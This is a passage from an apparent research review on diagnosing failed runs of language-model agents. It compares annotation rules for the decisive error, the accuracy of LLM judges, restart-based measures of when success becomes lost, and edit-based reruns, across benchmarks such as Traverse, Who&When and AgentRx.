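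Another result in ReInBench may bear on whether agents learn from a repair. Duan and colleagues formed 613 pairs by matching each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed. The later repair was at least as quick as the earlier one in 79.4% of cases for errors of the same type and 52.5% for different types. Many of these speed comparisons are probably ties, because the median repair took two steps.

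Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses a fix already in its record. This is plausible, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues noticed something similar in their simulated kitchen. Once GPT-4o had recovered from trying to use a station that already held another item, it seldom repeated the mistake.

But a same-type pair can exist only if the agent has already repaired one error of that type. The 200 pairs therefore contain mostly the kinds of error that agents can fix, and the later repair rate would be high even if the agent learned nothing from the earlier repair. Runs with many errors also count more heavily. A run with five errors, each repaired before the next begins, contributes ten pairs, while a run with two contributes one. A fairer test would compare how often agents repair a given type of error the first time it occurs in a run with how often they repair it the second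 time, whether or not the first repair succeeded.

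## Can a reader of the transcript find the decisive error?

A failed run often contains several errors, and the agent may have repaired some of them. Annotators need a rule for choosing the decisive one. Research groups have adopted different rules, so two careful readers of the same run can choose different steps.

### Rules for choosing a step

Suppose an agent has to report, in euros, a company's sales for last year. At step 3 it loads a spreadsheet whose name shows that it belongs to another company, and at step 5 it notices the mistake and loads the right one. At step 10 it filters the data for the wrong year. At step 20 it adds up dollar amounts without converting them. It never corrects the last two errors and submits a wrong total at step 30.

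For Traverse, Rahman and colleagues asked for the first mistake, repaired or not, so their annotators would choose step 3. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked for the earliest error in the causal chain that the agent does not recover from. The agent recovered from step 3, so by this definition the answer is step 10.

Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems (teams of language-model agents that take turns on one task), has a counterfactual rule. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. They imagine replacing the mistaken action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones change as needed to make them correct. If the new run is $\tau^{(i,t)}$, the mistake is decisive when

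$Z(\tau) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label.

If correcting a mistake is taken to make every later action correct too, this definition selects the first mistake in almost any run. In the sales example, correcting step 3 and everything after it gives the right total, so step 3 is decisive even though the agent had already repaired it. A narrower reading would change only the later actions that depended on the mistake. Then no step would qualify, because correcting step 10 leaves the error at step 20, and correcting step 20 leaves the error at step 10. In the study by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, three experts judged such cases by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, inspected the resulting labels and found that they generally mark the first mistake.

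Bi and colleagues themselves choose the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired at the end. The paper also describes TraceElephant, a dataset whose labels mark the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. *Aegis* (2025) labels the first unsuccessful subtask rather than a single step, and leaves out slips, such as a mistyped command, that the agent corrects and that don't affect the outcome.

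| Rule | Used by | Step in the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest wrong step | Rahman and colleagues | 3 |
| Earliest mistake whose correction brings success | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 3, or none on the narrower reading |
| Earliest error the agent does not recover from | Barke and colleagues | 10 |
| Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 10 |
| Error that best explains the outcome | Bi and colleagues | 10 or 20, whichever distorts the total more |
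| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | TraceElephant | 30, since the agent could still correct the total until it submitted |

AgentErrorBench, the dataset behind *AgentDebug*, contains annotated failures from GAIA, simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop. The error to be found is a root cause that spreads through later decisions. In the sales example, the errors at steps 10 and 20 fit that description equally well, since neither causes the other.

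### How AgentRx labels a run

Barke and colleagues' benchmark has 170 failed runs. GPT-4o produced 39 of them on tau-bench's retail tasks, and 42 come from Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services. Another 44, sampled from Who&When, are runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an "orchestrator". The last 45 come from a mix of Who&When and MAST, another collection of multi-agent runs.

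The annotators first marked every point at which an agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, including errors it later repaired. They then chose the critical step from this list. This choice was easy for most tau-bench and Flash runs, which have about 1.3 marked errors each, but the 44 Magentic-One runs have 295 errors, or almost seven per run.

One Magentic-One run shows what the second phase adds. The task required finding documents online and comparing the time spans they gave. WebSurfer, the agent that operates the browser, could not get reliable access to the documents, and the Who&When label marks this failure, at step 3, as the decisive error. Barke and colleagues also marked WebSurfer's failure to download a PDF at step 17. The orchestrator then handed the work to FileSurfer, an agent that reads files. At step 33, FileSurfer tried to open a file that didn't exist,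 although the download was in another folder. Barke and colleagues chose step 33 as the decisive error because the orchestrator had found a way around the earlier problems.

Their choice is more useful to a developer, who would otherwise try to fix web access when the agents already had a working alternative. But Barke and colleagues also say that the step 33 error made recovery impossible, which seems too strong. They report that the PDF was on the disk, so listing the folder's contents might have been enough to find it. Like the "unrecoverable" labels of Zhao and colleagues, their claim describes a single attempt.

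Three annotators labelled the same 30 runs, with an average pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Barke and colleagues present this as evidence that annotators can apply the paper's nine error categories consistently. The score therefore appears to measure agreement on the type of error, and it doesn't show that the annotators would choose the same step.

### Turning policies into checks

Labelling the 170 runs took 62.5 hours, so Barke and colleagues also built a program, AgentRx, to find the critical step automatically. It converts each log to a common format and uses a language model to write *constraints*, which are checkable statements about what should be true in the run. Some constraints come from the tool schemas (formal descriptions of each tool's inputs and outputs) and from the domain's policy, if there is one, which might forbid deleting data without the user's confirmation. Others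 come from the task and the steps so far. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint to recount the options in the tool's response, and the recount gave a different number.

Each constraint $C$ has a guard $G_C$, which equals 1 at the steps where the constraint applies. The program evaluates it only at those steps, with ordinary code where possible and otherwise with a language model. The result is a log of violations,

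$V = \{(k, C, e) : G_C = 1 \text{ at step } k, \text{ and evidence } e \text{ shows that } C \text{ is violated}\}$

A language model acting as a judge receives this log, the transcript, and a checklist of yes/no questions about each error category. It chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, and it may disregard the log.

The log can mislead the judge, because a real violation may be only a result of the critical error. In another Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps around the missing file. AgentRx's evidence centred on a content-policy block at step 51, and the judge chose that block as the critical error.

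The table below gives the share of runs in which GPT-5, as the judge, chose exactly the labelled step.

| Setting | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| MAST and Who&When mixture | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The Flash accuracy is high mainly because there are few steps to choose from. AgentRx helps most on tau-bench, where it finds the step in about five more runs, and on the mixture, where it finds it in about four more. The last column reports the best of several variants for each setting, and the best one on Flash used the checklist but no violations. Adding violations also did not help on Magentic-One with o3 as the judge.

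The 75% average improvement that Barke and colleagues highlight is a relative gain over the method from Who&When. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced the first release with 115 runs, reported a gain of 23.6 percentage points over prompting baselines. In the current version, the gain over the same judge working alone is 2 to 13 points.

### How far people agree

Traverse's kappa of 0.73 on the step may overstate how well the annotators agreed. If it includes runs that both annotators considered free of mistakes, their agreement on the other runs was lower. At least for the BixBench runs, the annotation screen also showed a language model's suggestions, although annotators were told to check every step themselves.

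Agreement was much lower in LongRCA Bench, whose runs average 156 recorded steps. Among 310 pairs of labels from computer-science students, 40.3% named the same step, 50.3% were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. Students who disagreed seem mostly to have blamed different errors, since disagreement over where the same error began would usually produce small gaps.

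Run length is one likely reason for the difference between the two studies, but the annotation rules also matter. Traverse annotators can stop at the first wrong step, while LongRCA Bench annotators have to follow each error to the end of the run and decide whether the agent repaired it and whether it affected the outcome. People can apply the Traverse rule more consistently, but the step it selects may have had no effect on the outcome.

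Some disagreements with the official labels in LongRCA Bench may be trivial. In steps 73 to 77 of a travel-planning run, an agent recorded several places to stay and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. The official label is step 73, but the itinerary used the place recorded at step 74. A reader who answered 74 would be marked wrong under exact scoring.

For Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs and marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed these until everyone agreed. This probably improved the labels, but it also means the final labels have no independent measure of agreement.

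### How well language models find the labelled step

The best automatic method in the original Who&When study found the step labelled as the decisive error in 14.2% of runs. Newer models do better on the same data. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured accuracies of 30.4% to 36.4% for five existing methods.

Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on Traverse runs in which annotators had found a first mistake. In the table, a judge "flags" a run if it reports an error anywhere in the run.

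| Judge | Software: flags the run | Software: exact step | Terminal: flags the run | Terminal: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 26.8% | 97.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 21.9% | 97.8% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62.1% | 12.1% | 93.4% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 7.2% | 92.2% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.2% | 17.9% | 92.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 73.6% | 19.1% | 84.5% | 22.7% |

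The best results are 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 is within three steps of the label in about half of the runs of each kind. It finds the exact step in 63.2% of the BixBench runs, but these are much shorter and there are only 38 of them.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges find it far easier to tell whether a run contains an error than to locate the error, but their figures give little evidence that judges can detect errors in coding and terminal runs. They measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that contain an error with the share of runs containing an error that the judge flags. The best scores are 69.9% on software tasks and 88.2% on terminal tasks. A judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs contain an error.

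The judges' instructions may explain part of their low accuracy. Annotators marked the first wrong step even if the agent later repaired it, but the judges' prompt defined an error as a step that contributed directly to a wrong outcome or prevented a correct solution. In the larger collection, agents solved 72% of the SWE-bench runs that contained a first mistake. If the benchmark has a similar mix, a judge that followed its prompt closely would pass over many of the mistakes the annotators marked. Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on their annotators' labels, and report that it finds the first mistake more often than the much larger judges. Scout may have learned the annotators' rule from these examples, which the other judges were not given.

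Ambiguous labels can't fully explain why readers miss the decisive error. Bi and colleagues took 303 successful runs from general-purpose and coding agents and inserted an error that made each one fail, so they knew the correct answer. When GPT-5.1 read a whole run at once, it found the inserted error in about 3% of cases. Their own system, AgentScope, found it in about 30% with the same model, but AgentScope has an advantage on this test because it looks for the same ten types of error that they inserted.

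Judges have particular trouble with early errors. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports that its system found the labelled step in 54% to 57% of cases when the error was near the middle of the run, but in only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. When an error occurs in the middle, the system can compare it with the correct steps before it, but after an early error almost the whole run rests on the same false basis. For early errors, the system tended to choose the step where the damage became most visible. In the GPT-5 website run described earlier, this would mean choosing the git error at step 23 instead of the mistake at step 2.

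The decisive error is even harder to find in long runs. On LongRCA Bench, the five methods that scored above 30% on Who&When scored between 2.8% and 13.2% with the same model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reached 24.1% with a method that retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction from another agent. Two students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so even a judge as good as one of them would probably score well below 100%.

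*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that explicitly tracks whether errors are repaired. It finds errors at individual steps, groups those that concern the same object, and classifies each group as resolved or still active before choosing the critical step. *AgentDebug* reports step accuracy 17% higher than the strongest alternative on AgentErrorBench, and a 26% relative improvement in task success when agents received its feedback. The improvement in task success doesn't prove that AgentDebug found the decisive step, because a hint about any real error may help an agent on its next attempt.

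### Runs without a turning point

All these scores assume that a failed run has a single decisive error. In Traverse, 588 of about 1,370 failed runs, or 43%, have no first mistake. The share is lowest for science, at 28%. Rahman and colleagues regard these failures as gradual and acknowledge that a single index simplifies failures with several causes.

Gradual failure is only one possible explanation for these 588 runs. Under their definition, a run has no first mistake only if every step is correct, so the annotators found no incorrect step in any of these runs. An agent might fix a bug sensibly and pass every test it can see, then fail a hidden test for a case missing from the problem report. No step would be wrong given the evidence available, so the run would have no first mistake, but it would not have failed gradually. Other runs may have reached the step limit or contain a mistake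 that the annotators missed.

Studies designed to identify one decisive error per run usually report one. Zhao and colleagues named one in all 1,184 of their failed runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded only 60 of 1,200 runs, for reasons that included unresolved ambiguity. The Who&When guidelines told annotators to name a single agent and a single step. Different tasks and models may explain some of the gap between these figures and Traverse's 43%, but the instructions probably explain much of it, because an annotator who has to choose a step will choose the most plausible one.

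Barke and colleagues marked 22 errors in one run where choosing a single decisive error is partly arbitrary. Between steps 13 and 60, WebSurfer failed nine times to find information for the date in the task, and from step 66 the orchestrator repeatedly tried to get the answer by email. If any one of the nine searches had succeeded, the run might have passed, so each failure could count as decisive under the Who&When definition. The first gets the label only because the definition breaks ties by choosing the earliest error. That label would also suggest that the run was lost at step 13, when the agents still had eight more searches to try. Restarting the agents before and after each search could show when their chance of success disappeared.

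## What does restarting an agent from points in its own run show?

In the run with nine failed searches, a researcher could compare the pass rates of restarts from just before and just after each search. If the two rates match, that search didn't lower the agent's chance of passing, even if it looks bad in the transcript.

Shen and colleagues applied this method to 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 15,576 restarts in all. The agent's chance of success mostly did not fall at the steps that language-model judges and one human annotator had marked as the first mistake.

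### Rebuilding a step and carrying on

A run's record includes every command the agent issued, so Shen and colleagues rerun those commands in order in a fresh copy of the task's container. After each step, they compare the output and changed files with the original, ignoring details that change every time, such as timestamps. They drop the run at the first real difference, because restarting from a slightly different state would no longer test the original run.

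Of the 94 attempted rebuilds, 70 (74%) matched the original run to the end. Most of the other 24 printed something that changes with each execution, such as a random token, and 14 of them stopped matching at a Python script or a test. Runs in which the agent did a lot of testing may therefore be underrepresented in the sample.

A restarted agent receives only the original messages up to the chosen step, so it has no hint that the earlier attempt failed. It may use only as many steps as the original run had left. The estimate of the prefix value is the share of restarts that pass SWE-bench's tests.

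Measuring every step precisely would cost too much, so the search proceeds in stages:

1. Restart the agent eight times from the beginning, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the last step but one.
2. Where the pass rate falls by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, restart eight times from the midpoint. Repeat in the half with the larger fall until it lies between two consecutive steps. Do this for at most three such gaps.
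3. Raise both sides of the largest fall to 32 restarts.
4. Look for the point of no return, using 24 restarts per candidate step.
5. Restart at least 16 times from just before and just after each step that a judge has labelled as the first mistake.

One run takes 331 restarts on average, of which about 55 serve only to test the judges.

### From pass rates to a curve

The drop at step $t$ is the prefix value before the step minus the value after it:

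$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$

The drop is negative if the step improved the agent's prospects. In a failed run the value starts at the agent's usual pass rate on the task and ends at 0, so the drops add up to that pass rate. The *concentration* measures how much of the loss happened in a single step,

$C = \dfrac{\max_t \Delta_t^+}{\sum_t \Delta_t^+}, \qquad \Delta_t^+ = \max(\Delta_t, 0)$

Suppose a five-step run has the prefix values 0.50, 0.50, 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, starting with the value before the agent acts. The drops are 0, 0.05, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05. The largest is 0.35, at step 3, and the drops sum to 0.50, so the concentration $C$ is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. If the value had fallen by 0.10 at every step, $C$ would be 0.2. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" (a sharp loss) when $C$ is at least 0.5 and "erosion" (a gradual loss) when it is lower.

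Small samples distort this measure. In the same example, eight restarts from each of the first three points might happen to give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50. The raw figures then show a drop of 0.25 that is only noise, the sum of the positive drops rises to 0.75, and $C$ falls to 0.53. One more chance drop like this would make the loss look gradual. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a curve that can never rise. On 2,000 simulated curves of known shape, this raised the share classified correctly from 49% to 92%.

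The fit also hides real recoveries, although Shen and colleagues found only two rises in pass rate too large to be noise. In one of them, a Django run, two of eight restarts from step 60 passed, compared with all eight from step 70. The agent had recovered during those ten steps, but it later went wrong again.

### Certifying a point of no return

The standard of 24 restarts without a pass comes from the Wilson interval, a common confidence interval for proportions. With no passes in $n$ restarts, its one-sided 95% upper bound is

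$U = \dfrac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.645$

If all eight restarts fail, $U$ is 2.71/10.71, or about 0.25, which is too high to conclude that the chance of success is below the 15% threshold. If all 24 restarts fail, $U$ is 2.71/26.71, or about 0.10, which is below the threshold. An agent with a true 15% chance of success would fail eight times in a row 27% of the time and 24 times in a row only 2% of the time.

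All 47 runs have a certified point, but this is less informative than it sounds because a failed run always ends at a value of zero. In one run, the certified step is step 99 of 100. A more useful figure is how long the agent still had some chance of success after the largest drop in value. The median was two steps in runs with a sharp loss and 13 in runs with a gradual one.

The certification can also miss a later rise in the value. By definition the value must stay low at every later step, but the search tests a candidate and then works backwards from it. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, Shen and colleagues certified step 76, yet all eight restarts from step 96 passed. The recorded run may have recovered by taking a turn that few restarts from step 76 would take. At step 96, four steps from the limit, the agent presumably had little left to do except submit its work, but the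 original run reached step 100 and failed.

In two other runs, the certified point is step 0, before the agent has acted, although the agent had passed each of those tasks in two of its eight original attempts. Those passes were probably lucky, since Shen and colleagues later ran 24 new attempts at one of the two tasks and all failed.

Step limits can change where the largest drop occurs, and they also affect the rest of the data. Across the study, 31% of restarts ran out of steps, and 62% did when the original run had also reached the limit.

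### Sharp and gradual loss

Restarting a failed run can show which step ruined the agent's chance of success only if the agent had a chance to begin with. Shen and colleagues therefore took failed runs only from tasks that the agent had passed between two and six times out of eight. These were 21 of the 150 tasks and accounted for 84 of the agent's 380 failed runs. Another 280 failures, about three-quarters of the total, came from tasks it passed once or never, where it had little chance of success to lose.

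Of the 47 runs measured, 17 had a sharp loss and 30 a gradual one. This split depends on the cut-off, since four of the 17 have a concentration of just 0.50. Sampling noise, however, probably makes the count of sharp losses too low. In the simulations, the procedure misclassified about a fifth of one family of sharp drops as gradual, but almost never classified gradual drops as sharp.

Judges reading a transcript can miss a sharp loss. In a run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the fitted prefix value fell from 0.65 to 0 at step 19, three steps before the agent first changed a file. All four judges read the transcript and said it contained no mistake.

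In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent's chance of success fell gradually. Six of eight restarts from step 5 passed. At step 7 the agent came to think that a function called `cancel()` was producing invalid numbers, and its chances shrank over the next twenty steps as it pursued this idea. By step 28 the task was lost, and no single step accounted for more than a fifth of the total drop.

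### Where the labels fall

The four judges, all OpenAI models, read each run with the first-mistake prompt that Rahman and colleagues wrote for Traverse. On the 47 failed runs, they gave 188 answers, of which 162 named a step and 26 were "no mistake". For 107 of the 162 answers that named a step (66%), the agent passed at least as often when restarted just after the named step as when restarted just before it.

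Only seven of the 188 answers fell on the step with the largest drop. Another 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 after the certified point of no return. In one run on the requests web library, the agent decided at step 24 that a security fix in Python explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test this. Its pass rate fell from 6 of 16 before step 25 to 2 of 24 after it. Two judges marked step 24, and the other two marked step 35, where the agent applied its mistaken fix, six steps after the point of no return.

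The count of seven in 188 understates the judges' accuracy. It treats step 24 as a miss, for example, even though steps 24 and 25 belong to the same wrong idea. The two GPT-6 judges were within three steps of the largest drop in 32% of runs. The measured location of the largest drop is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own search on the fitted curves, it returned the exact largest-drop step in 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%, so even a judge that always picked the true step would often miss the measured one.

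The 66% also needs some care, because with 16 restarts on each side, a true drop from 0.40 to 0.30 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. In a run where the loss is spread over dozens of steps, most correct labels would land on steps with no measurable drop. A better test is the share of the total loss that lies in the three steps centred on the label, which is 4% for a randomly chosen step.

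| Reader | Successful runs marked with a mistake | Failed runs marked "no mistake" | Tested labels with no fall in value | Share of loss around the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 | 21 of 36 | 9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 | 26 of 34 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 8% |
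| Human annotator | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 14% |

The best readers did about four times as well as chance but still missed more than four-fifths of the loss. The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so they are close to being a single judge.

The second column comes from ten successful runs that Shen and colleagues mixed in without telling the readers. The researchers count marks on these runs as false alarms. A successful run can contain a mistake, but the prompt covers only errors that contribute to a wrong outcome, so eight marked runs out of ten is too many.

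The human annotator, who has a software-engineering background and did not know which runs had failed, was much more careful about successful runs. In the failed runs, the annotator named 23 steps. Two were at the largest drop in value, and ten came after the point of no return. Only ten of the 23 labels had restarts, and the value did not fall at five of those ten. One annotator and ten tested labels are too few to show whether people in general do better than the judges.

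Shen and colleagues repeated the study with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and got 60 failed runs, 20 with a sharp loss and 40 with a gradual one. The value did not fall at 63% of the judges' labels, and 14 of 240 answers matched the step with the largest drop. These results are weaker than they appear because 58% of the restarts ran out of steps, well above the 35% limit Shen and colleagues had set for a reliable measurement.

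In some of its runs, however, the judges' marks clearly differ from the fitted values. In one scikit-learn run, the judges all marked step 20 or 22, but the fitted value was still about 0.91 after step 52. The agent lost the task at step 53, when it submitted its work.

### Wrong steps and costly steps

Rahman and colleagues' definition of an error supports a good reply to these results. They count a step as an error if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, regardless of how much it harmed the run, so a label on a step with no drop may still be correct.

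An agent might misread a file, for example, but nearly always read it again before acting. The misreading is an error, but it barely lowers the prefix value, which already accounts for the likely repair. Habitual errors are a more serious problem for the restart method. Suppose a sales report must be in euros, but the agent never converts the dollar figures. Its pass rate is zero from the first step, so no step shows a drop, even though a reader could spot the missing conversion in the transcript. Restarts compare a run with what the same agent usually does, so they can't detect a mistake that the agent always makes.

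Some steps that hurt an agent's chances are not errors, either. The file search in the matplotlib run described earlier left the agent with almost no chance of success, but it was reasonable, and a careful annotator would not mark it. A developer who wants to correct a model's habits therefore needs someone to read the transcripts, while an operator deciding whether to let a run continue needs the prefix value.

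The reply doesn't justify Rahman and colleagues' description, in Traverse, of the first mistake as "the step that decides the run". That is a claim about how much value the agent loses at that step, and the restarts are evidence against it. This evidence is indirect because nearly all the labels that Shen and colleagues tested came from language models, and the judges that Rahman and colleagues tried seldom chose the same step as the human annotators. The restarts did not cover Traverse's own runs, so they don't show how much value the agents lost at the steps Traverse's annotators chose.

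### Restarting with a different model

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version of the method on travel-planning tasks, where an agent looks up trains, hotels and restaurants and builds an itinerary that must meet the traveller's conditions. The researchers kept the first $k$ steps of a failed run, including its search results, and had a fixed model continue from there without feedback. The last $k$ from which the continuation succeeded marks the point where the error became locked in.

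The probe located the lock-in point in 20 runs. It was in the middle of the run in 14, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. Zhang, Popa and colleagues also used a rule-based program to look for visible conflicts between the itinerary and the data. It found one in 27 of 112 failed runs, and in all 27 the agent had retrieved the correct value earlier and wrote the wrong one only when it put the final plan together. They conclude that errors become visible late, several steps after they can no longer be repaired.

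The two results are less consistent than this suggests. If the correct hotel price is in the record and the agent has not yet written the plan, a continuation from that point should still be able to succeed, so the lock-in point should be near the end. One explanation is that the probe and the program mostly detected different failures. Another is that the continuing model also tends to ignore data it has already retrieved, in which case it would fail from late prefixes even though nothing in them was wrong.

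The probe also differs from the prefix value because one fixed model continued every run, while the failures came from experiments with Qwen3-235B and several Claude models. The result therefore describes what that model could have done with another agent's work. The outcome of a single continuation is also partly luck. If the chance of success stayed at 50% for ten steps in a row, one try from each step would most often put the lock-in at the tenth step, even though the chance of success had not changed there. When Zhang, Popa and colleagues used a single try with Claude Opus 4.5, the result was within one step of the majority label in 63% of cases.

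### Restarting with an edit

Plain restarts show when an agent lost its chance of success but not what would have saved the run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests proposed explanations of a failure by changing the run. A language model splits a failed multi-agent run into *trials*, each made up of a plan and the attempt to carry it out, and names a suspected mistake in each trial. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent at that step. The system restores the saved state, inserts the new message and continues the run, three times per edit. This is close to a literal test of the Who&When definition of a decisive error.

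The agents ran on GPT-4o, using the Magentic-One framework for web and general-assistant questions and AG2 for maths problems. Ma and colleagues count an explanation as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns pass, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little or no progress. In most of the inconclusive cases, the agents did not carry out the edit. A few explanations, not shown in the table, were partly confirmed.

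| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that passed | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

In one refuted case, the proposed mistake, which seemed plausible from the transcript, was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file with railway passenger numbers. The edit told the agent to open the file. The agent did so, but it had already opened the same file in the original run, and the task failed again.

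A pass after an edit doesn't show that the edit caused it, because the agent might also have passed if restarted without one. Qwen3.6-27B often passed when restarted without edits from the middle of runs it had failed. Ma and colleagues compare their edits with two methods that critique and revise the final answer, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of another try. Restarting from the same steps without edits would separate them, and the difference between the two pass rates would be a fair measure of the edit's effect. An edit can also help by supplying a useful hint, even when the step it replaced was harmless.

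Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failed run, which is a problem for any label that names a single decisive error. They reviewed the 29 GAIA runs in Who&When and judged the official label uncertain in 14. Nine of those runs contained several trials, each with its own mistake, and in seven they saw no clear error at the labelled step (some runs had more than one problem).

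Some of the inconclusive cases were also useful because they exposed gaps in the agent's tools that better instructions could not overcome. For one question, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the reference it needed was, but the agent had no command for this and scrolled down a single screen. After Ma and colleagues added a command for jumping to the end of a page and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive GAIA runs could be solved by editing messages alone.

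## Does an error go unrepaired because it is hidden or because it is severe?

An agent can leave an error unrepaired because nothing it observes reveals the error, or because it has detected the error but can't undo it. Better checks and error messages would help only in the first case. Studies of finished runs contain evidence of both cases but rarely separate them.

### Two properties of an error

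*Detectability* is whether anything the agent sees reveals the error. An error can be detectable even if the agent overlooks it. *Severity* is how much of its chance of success the agent loses if the error stands. If the agent would solve the task with probability $p$ once the error is gone and $q$ if it stays, the severity is

$s = p - q$

This is not the same as the drop in prefix value, which already allows for repair. If the agent repairs the error with probability $r$, and the repair uses no steps, the drop is

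$\Delta = p - [\,r p + (1-r)\,q\,] = (1-r)\,s$

An error with severity 0.8 that the agent repairs 90% of the time lowers the prefix value by 0.08. An error with severity 0.1 that it repairs 20% of the time lowers the value by the same amount. Someone using only restarts would judge the two errors equally harmful.

| | Something the agent sees reveals it | Nothing the agent sees reveals it |
|---|---|---|
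| **Low severity** | The agent mistypes a command that lists a folder, and the terminal prints "command not found" | A tool returns a wrong stock count that no later step uses |
| **High severity** | The agent misreads "sudo: not found" and builds a directory in the wrong place | A directory change fails without a message, and the agent builds a website outside the repository |

The misread message comes from a run by Gemini 2.5 Pro that Zhao and colleagues annotated. The task was to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. The agent tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and the terminal returned an error saying that sudo was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory in its home folder instead. But its second command was written to create /srv/shared first and call sudo only if that worked. Since that command produced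 the sudo error, /srv/shared must already have existed.

A severe error is also not always hard to repair. The misplaced "SEA" in the flight search and the failed directory change were both easy to fix early on, although either could ruin the task if the agent left it in place. Many errors stay hidden only because the agent doesn't look. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to the agent ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information.

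### Errors that give no sign

In the failed terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at about step 12. Among runs that showed a visible sign of the error, the median first sign came at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that signs typically appear around ten steps after the decisive error.

The difference between two medians can be far from the typical gap within a run. The medians for the decisive error and the lock-in are five steps apart, but the median gap between them within a run is one step. The delay before a visible sign may also be shorter than ten steps in a typical run. Even if the sign appears after lock-in, the run may still be recoverable.

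Rahman and colleagues looked at whether agents notice their first mistake. Language-model judges read the agent's reasoning after the mistake and found that in 38.5% of runs it never acknowledged going wrong. When agents did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. They caught the mistake without a visible failure in only about one run in seven.

These figures could overstate how often agents miss their errors, since an agent can fix one without mentioning it, as some did in ReInBench. Rahman and colleagues instead call their measure a lower bound, because it depends on the agent's reasoning being visible.

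They also report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs end on a step labelled correct, and describe these failures as silent. An operator who checked only the last step would miss most failures. But annotators labelled about 91% of all steps in the software and terminal runs correct, so the 84.1% doesn't show that failed runs are unusually likely to end on a step that looks correct. The last step is often a command that submits the work, which can be a sound action even when the work is wrong.

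### Errors that agents see and leave in place

Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so hidden errors probably aren't the whole explanation for failure. Agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

Those percentages must be shares of the runs that received a signal, since only 74% of successful runs had one. Agents solved 6% of the about 573 runs in which they received a signal but never responded. Even in the about 730 runs in which they did respond, they solved only 57%.

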